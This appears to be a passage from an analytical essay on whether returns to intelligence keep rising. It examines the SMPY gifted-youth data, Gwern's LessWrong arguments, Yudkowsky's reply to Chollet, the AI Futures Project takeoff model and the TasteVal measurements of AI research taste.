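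All of these depend on an initial edge. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think there are relatively few real-world tasks in which AI can far outdo people as it does in chess. They believe, for instance, that trained people already forecast elections almost as well as chance allows. If they are right about a task, there is no edge for competition to magnify. Gwern's argument is stronger for tasks in which people constantly make mistakes, and he counts chess among them, even at grandmaster level.

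### Many steps

Edges can also build up over many steps. Gwern's illustration is a match between Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at about 2882, and the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3358. Chess ratings imply an expected score for each game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358) / 400)) ≈ 0.94

If draws are ignored, Komodo has a 94% chance of beating Carlsen in each game. It would win at least three games, and therefore the match, in about 99.8% of five-game matches.

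However, an edge of 94% to 6% is large. A player who wins 55% of games would win a five-game match only 59% of the time, a 101-game match about 84% of the time, and a 1,001-game match about 99.9% of the time. A slight edge becomes decisive only over very many rounds, and the luck in each round must be largely independent of the luck in the others. Trading, hacking attempts and the moves within a single chess game can meet these conditions. A war or an election happens once, although each contains many smaller decisions.

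Advantages may multiply in a different way in science. Gwern notes that many career and intellectual outcomes roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which most people have low values and a few have very high ones. This distribution arises when an outcome is the product of many factors, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman's test missed, proposed this model for scientific output.

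Suppose a scientist has to find a good problem, solve it, recognise the result, write it up and get it published. Someone with a 50% chance of succeeding at each stage completes all five about 3.1% of the time, while someone with a 60% chance does so about 7.8% of the time. The second scientist is 20% better at every stage but produces about two and a half times as much.

This amplification occurs only if intelligence helps at every stage. If the more able scientist is better at solving the problem but no better at the other four stages, the success rate is 3.75% and output rises by only 20%. Gwern's own list treats intelligence as one factor among several, so raising it alone would bring no amplification. The larger effect requires an AI that is also more persistent, more creative and better at everything else the work involves. That is possible, since software does not get tired, but SMPY's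 test scores are not evidence for it.

Some stages may not benefit from greater intelligence at all. In a Hacker News discussion of *Complexity no Bar to AI*, one reader pointed out that physicists have to wait for particle accelerators to be built, and that a computer could not build one faster just by thinking faster. If experiments take up half the time of a project, even instantaneous thinking would only halve its length.

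SMPY offers a rough check on the log-normal model. If each additional IQ point improved every stage by the same percentage, each point should multiply success by a constant factor. In Hsu's doctorate rates, each point multiplies the rate by about 1.06 between the population average and the top 1%, and by about 1.04 between the top 1% and the top 1 in 10,000. The factor falls, as it would with diminishing returns, but the doctorate rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off eventually. The number of patents or papers per person would be a fairer test.

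### How much people differ

The weakest step in Gwern's reasoning is probably the claim that people differ little. Another Hacker News reader objected that similar reaction times and digit spans reflect basic brain operations, while much of intelligence may lie in learned methods. Physicists after Newton could solve problems that earlier physicists could not because they had his methods, though their brains were no better. Two people with similar brains could differ enormously in the methods they have learned, and the wide range of human achievement might reflect equally wide differences in thinking.

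If so, SMPY shows large differences in ability leading to large differences in achievement, not small differences being amplified. An AI only slightly more able than people would then probably achieve only slightly better results. The objection weakens the general case for powerful AI less, because a machine might also acquire far better methods than any person has.

It is also unclear what would count as a small difference. Someone who can repeat seven digits backwards remembers more than twice as many as someone who can repeat three, but there are 10,000 times as many possible seven-digit sequences as three-digit ones. IQ can't be used to choose between these measures, because it is an ordinal scale.

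### Contests and total output

Several of SMPY's outcomes are competitive. Universities have a limited number of tenured posts, and an inventor who comes second usually gets no patent. Suppose two scientists compete for one post, in which one would write 21 papers over a career and the other 20. If the more productive one wins, the data show one success and one failure, but science gains only one more paper than if the other had won. A study that counts posts could therefore find large returns to ability for individuals even if more ability added little to total output.

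Gwern can reply that AI systems and people would also compete. If an AI trades against human investors or attacks a network that people are defending, winning matters more than the margin, and a small but reliable edge may be enough. Contests are therefore a reasonable comparison when asking whether AI could take power or jobs from people. They are a poor guide to how much faster an AI would cure diseases, because the gain there is the difference between what the AI discovers and what people would have discovered without it.

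## Whether a trend among people extends to machines

People debating superintelligence can use SMPY's results to rebut the claim that extra intelligence brings no further benefit above an IQ of about 130. They can also use them to predict that an AI far above the human range would achieve far more than any person does. Data on people are enough for the rebuttal, because the claim is about people. The prediction also requires that the trend continue beyond the ablest people ever tested and that it hold for machines.

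### What a point of IQ measures

IQ is an ordinal scale, so a score of 130 means only that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that they have 30% more of anything than the average person. The bell curve is a convention, and any other scores that kept people in the same order would represent the ranking just as well.

The choice of scores affects the shape of the returns. In an invented example, 5% of people with an IQ of 115 earn a patent, 10% at 130 and 15% at 145, so returns per IQ point are constant. Suppose that psychologists instead measured ability by how many rules a person can combine when solving a pattern puzzle. The same patent rates could then show any of three shapes:

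| Rules combined at IQ 115, 130 and 145 | Gain per rule, 115 to 130 | Gain per rule, 130 to 145 | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 5 points | 5 points | constant |
| 4, 5, 7 | 5 points | 2.5 points | diminishing |
| 4, 6, 7 | 2.5 points | 5 points | increasing |

Even when a measure has clear units, the choice of scale affects whether returns appear to increase. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why do people think intelligence will be easy* points out that an agent whose accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% can plan ten times further ahead. If every step of a plan must be right, an agent with 90% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, one with 99% about 69, and one with 99.9% about 693. The return per percentage point of accuracy increases steeply, but each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the plan about ten times longer, so the proportional return is constant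 on that scale.

### Gwern's exchanges on LessWrong

Gwern raised the problem of units himself in comments from about August 2011 on PhilGoetz's 2009 post *Information theory and FOOM*. He suggested that each additional IQ point represents less actual intelligence than the one before. Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, objected that studies like Benbow's (SMPY) show sizeable continuing effects on earnings, patents and tenure. Gwern accepted that the effects were real, but replied that the studies do not show that each point is as valuable as the previous one, and "certainly" do not show increasing returns.

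Gwern returned to the subject in the comments on *What resources have increasing marginal utility?*, a post of 14 June 2014 by Qiaochu_Yuan (2014). One reader had suggested intelligence as an answer. Another, knb, doubted it, because extremely intelligent people do not seem to dominate the world and the returns seem to diminish past an IQ of 130 or 140. Gwern pointed to the high average SAT scores at Ivy League universities, and complained that people interpret diminishing returns as "no returns".

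Gwern then argued that even diminishing returns could add up over a large enough increase in IQ. His example was an IQ of 475, which is 25 standard deviations above the mean. The number came from slides by Steve Hsu, who had estimated how far intelligence might rise in someone with every favourable genetic variant. Even granting every assumption about diminishing returns above 130, Gwern thought such a person would probably rule the world.

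The total gain from higher intelligence depends on how quickly the gain from each additional standard deviation shrinks. If each standard deviation brings 10% less than the one before, 25 of them bring about nine times as much as the first. If each brings half as much as the one before, 25 bring only about twice as much as the first. Gwern's conclusion is plausible in the first case and doubtful in the second, and the problem of units makes it hard to tell from human data which case is closer to the truth.

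An IQ of 475 also has no clear meaning as a rank. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^137 would reach it, while the ablest of 7 billion people would score about 195. The commenter satt asked how anyone could distinguish a gain of 25 standard deviations from one of 15, 10 or even 7. Gwern conceded that the claim might be untestable in practice. He also mentioned a maize experiment in which 100 generations of selection produced high-oil and low-oil strains that differed by 32 of the original standard deviations. The experiment shows that breeding can push a trait far beyond its natural range, but researchers could measure the change in that case because oil can be weighed.

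His main opponent, Desrtopa, did not deny that minds beyond the human range could exist and be very powerful, but objected that this is not evidence of increasing returns. By analogy, someone with hundreds of trillions of dollars could solve problems that someone with tens of billions could not, even though each extra dollar is worth less than the one before.

Desrtopa is right about this, and Gwern largely conceded it in his answer. He said that the existing influence of high-IQ people fits both increasing and decreasing returns, and sets only a lower bound on what enhanced people or AIs might do. He also proposed that diminishing returns to IQ might come from human biology, with each standard deviation containing less "objective intelligence" than the last. That is possible, but he offered it as a conjecture, and SMPY has no independent measure of intelligence that could test it.

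### Minds outside the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet, which MIRI published in 2017, starts from how little human brains differ. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It also could not have contained much new machinery, because complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species, and individuals differ mainly in the details. If a mental ability needed ten genes and half the population had each one, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination strongly.

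Yudkowsky concludes that differences between people set no bound on how far minds can differ. The fact that the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets does not show that humans cannot reach the Moon. No person could invent the strategy of Go alone and then beat the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. He can also easily imagine a world in which the mathematician John von Neumann is no more impressive than he was in ours, but a mind with 100 times his brain, running a million times faster, achieves an enormous amount.

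This argument is strong against Chollet, who inferred a limit on machines from the limited achievements of brilliant people. It also weakens the use of SMPY to predict large gains from machines. By the same reasoning, a rise in achievement among people does not show that machines would keep gaining. It is just as easy to imagine a world in which the top 1 in 10,000 earn more doctorates and patents than the rest of the top 1%, but a mind far beyond them achieves little more than they do.

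The rise in achievement with ability among people is still some evidence about machines. A plateau could occur because human brains had reached a limit, or because better thinking had stopped helping. Only the second would also restrict machines. SMPY's results make it unlikely that better thinking stops helping within the range of ability it studied, at least for the achievements it counted.

### Putting people and machines on one scale

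Extending the human trend to AI requires a way to convert differences between people into differences between machines. A LessWrong contributor has attempted this using test questions. As developers train AI models with more computing power, the models' chance of passing a given test follows an S-shaped curve. It typically rises from 10% to 90% as effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows about tenfold. People's chance of answering an IQ question correctly follows a similar curve, rising from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. The estimate treats the two rises as equivalent, so 50 IQ points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute. The human range from 55 to 145 spans 90 points, which corresponds to a factor of about 63 in effective compute, or close to two orders of magnitude.

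On the same conversion, an AI at Gwern's figure of IQ 475 would need about 30 million times the effective compute of an AI at IQ 100. The estimate is very rough. Its author allows anything from 25 to 100 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute, so the human range could span a factor of as little as 8 or as much as 4,000.

The comparison also uses whole tests for AI but single questions for IQ. AI takes longer to go from 10% to 90% on a test that mixes easy and hard questions than on any one question in it, so the width of the AI curve partly reflects how people designed the test. If single questions needed only half as much progress, the human range would shrink to about one order of magnitude. Even a precise conversion would measure only how much computing power higher intelligence requires, not what the additional intelligence achieves.

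Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use differences between human researchers to estimate how much AI research would speed up as AIs get smarter. Their *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) centres on "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. They also use differences between people to define superintelligence, as an AI whose lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional at virtually all intellectual tasks.

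In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies research taste by about 1.5. The model applies roughly the same factor above the human range, until taste approaches an assumed limit. An AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median would have about 51 times the median research taste (3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7), before any adjustment for the limit. The model also assumes that AIs gain a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute.

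A constant factor is a strong assumption. The forecasters checked it within the human range by surveying only 12 people, whose answers fitted it well. In Hsu's doctorate rates, which have a ceiling of 100%, the factor fell as ability rose. Nobody has data on researchers nine standard deviations above the median. The forecasters acknowledge that many of their parameters are intuitive guesses.

The factor helps determine whether research taste alone could drive an intelligence explosion. In the model, that happens only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

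### Uneven ability

All these conversions assume that an AI has an overall level of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that it has no such level. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing that ability to one number would require listing the goals and weighting each one, and they see only arbitrary ways to do that.

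Suppose a person scores 50 out of 100 at both proving theorems and running a project, while an AI scores 95 at theorems and 20 at projects. The AI comes out ahead if the two skills count equally, with an average of 57.5, but behind if projects count three times as much as theorems, with an average of about 39. AI researchers recognise this unevenness. One participant interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spoke of "model spikiness" and contrasted AI's strength in mathematics with its weakness in creative writing.

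Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the point to IQ tests. People who are good at the puzzles in these tests may also have a wider set of abilities, but a language model can score above the human average without having them. The same problem affects any attempt to apply SMPY's results to AI. A high SAT-M score at 12 predicts a patent 25 years later partly because children who reason well about mathematics tend to have other abilities that inventors need. An AI with a perfect SAT-M score might have none of those other abilities.

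Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they cite Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are also mostly separate. If that were so, it would be surprising that a single test in early adolescence predicts success in so many different careers. Uneven abilities also don't make an AI weak. They warn that a system's strange mistakes are not proof that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. An AI could transform drug design while remaining poor at fiction. Their argument is a reason to measure the returns to intelligence separately for each kind of work.

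### Experiments, data and time

Chollet also argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents look for, and often find, ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing. He imagined AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that AI might then progress 50 times as fast, partly because the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

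His figure implies that very little of the work involves waiting. If thinking speeds up 1,000 times and everything else takes as long as before, the work as a whole can go fifty times faster only if everything else took up no more than about 2% of the original time. Choosing different experiments can reduce that share, but nobody knows by how much.

The AI Futures Project includes one such bottleneck in its model. Once AIs write all the code, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The model has no separate constraint for data. Eli, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might become scarce. He and his colleague Daniel expect a faster intelligence explosion than the model's forecast. One of Eli's reasons is that AI projects with abundant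 labour could turn to research that needs less computing power.

### Measured returns in AI research

Researchers can now test some of this directly on AI systems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight tasks resemble real AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested proposed each experiment, and the same separate AI always wrote and ran the code. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at most 40 hours of computing time on a single graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

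The main measure is the compute multiplier. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the processor time has a multiplier of 2. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of a model's general ability. Up to December 2025, the multiplier was about 1.05 times as high for each additional point on the index. Since then, it has been about 1.16 times as high for each point. On this measure, the returns to general ability rose as AI reached and passed the level of human experts, and they show no sign of a plateau there. The result is also direct evidence about bottlenecks, since an AI that chooses experiments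 better needs less computing power for them.

Final scores, by contrast, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. The two measures can diverge because researchers often make most of their progress early and then improve slowly. For example, an expert might score 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, while a model reaches 100 after 10 hours and ends at 104. The model has a compute multiplier of 4, but its final result is only 4% better. A company would care about the multiplier if it wants the same results sooner, and about the final score if it wants the best possible result.

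When Jaffe and Sherburn only made Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by 53%. The increase in the multiplier was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The tasks were also easier than frontier research in important ways. Every submission received a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks this too could be chance. They classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts produced none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

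Jaffe and Sherburn then put their measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model, replacing a lower rate that Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed. The share of simulations in which research taste alone drives an intelligence explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that it also holds in frontier research, where experiments are far larger and run in parallel, and that AI is improving just as fast at choosing which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal does not test.
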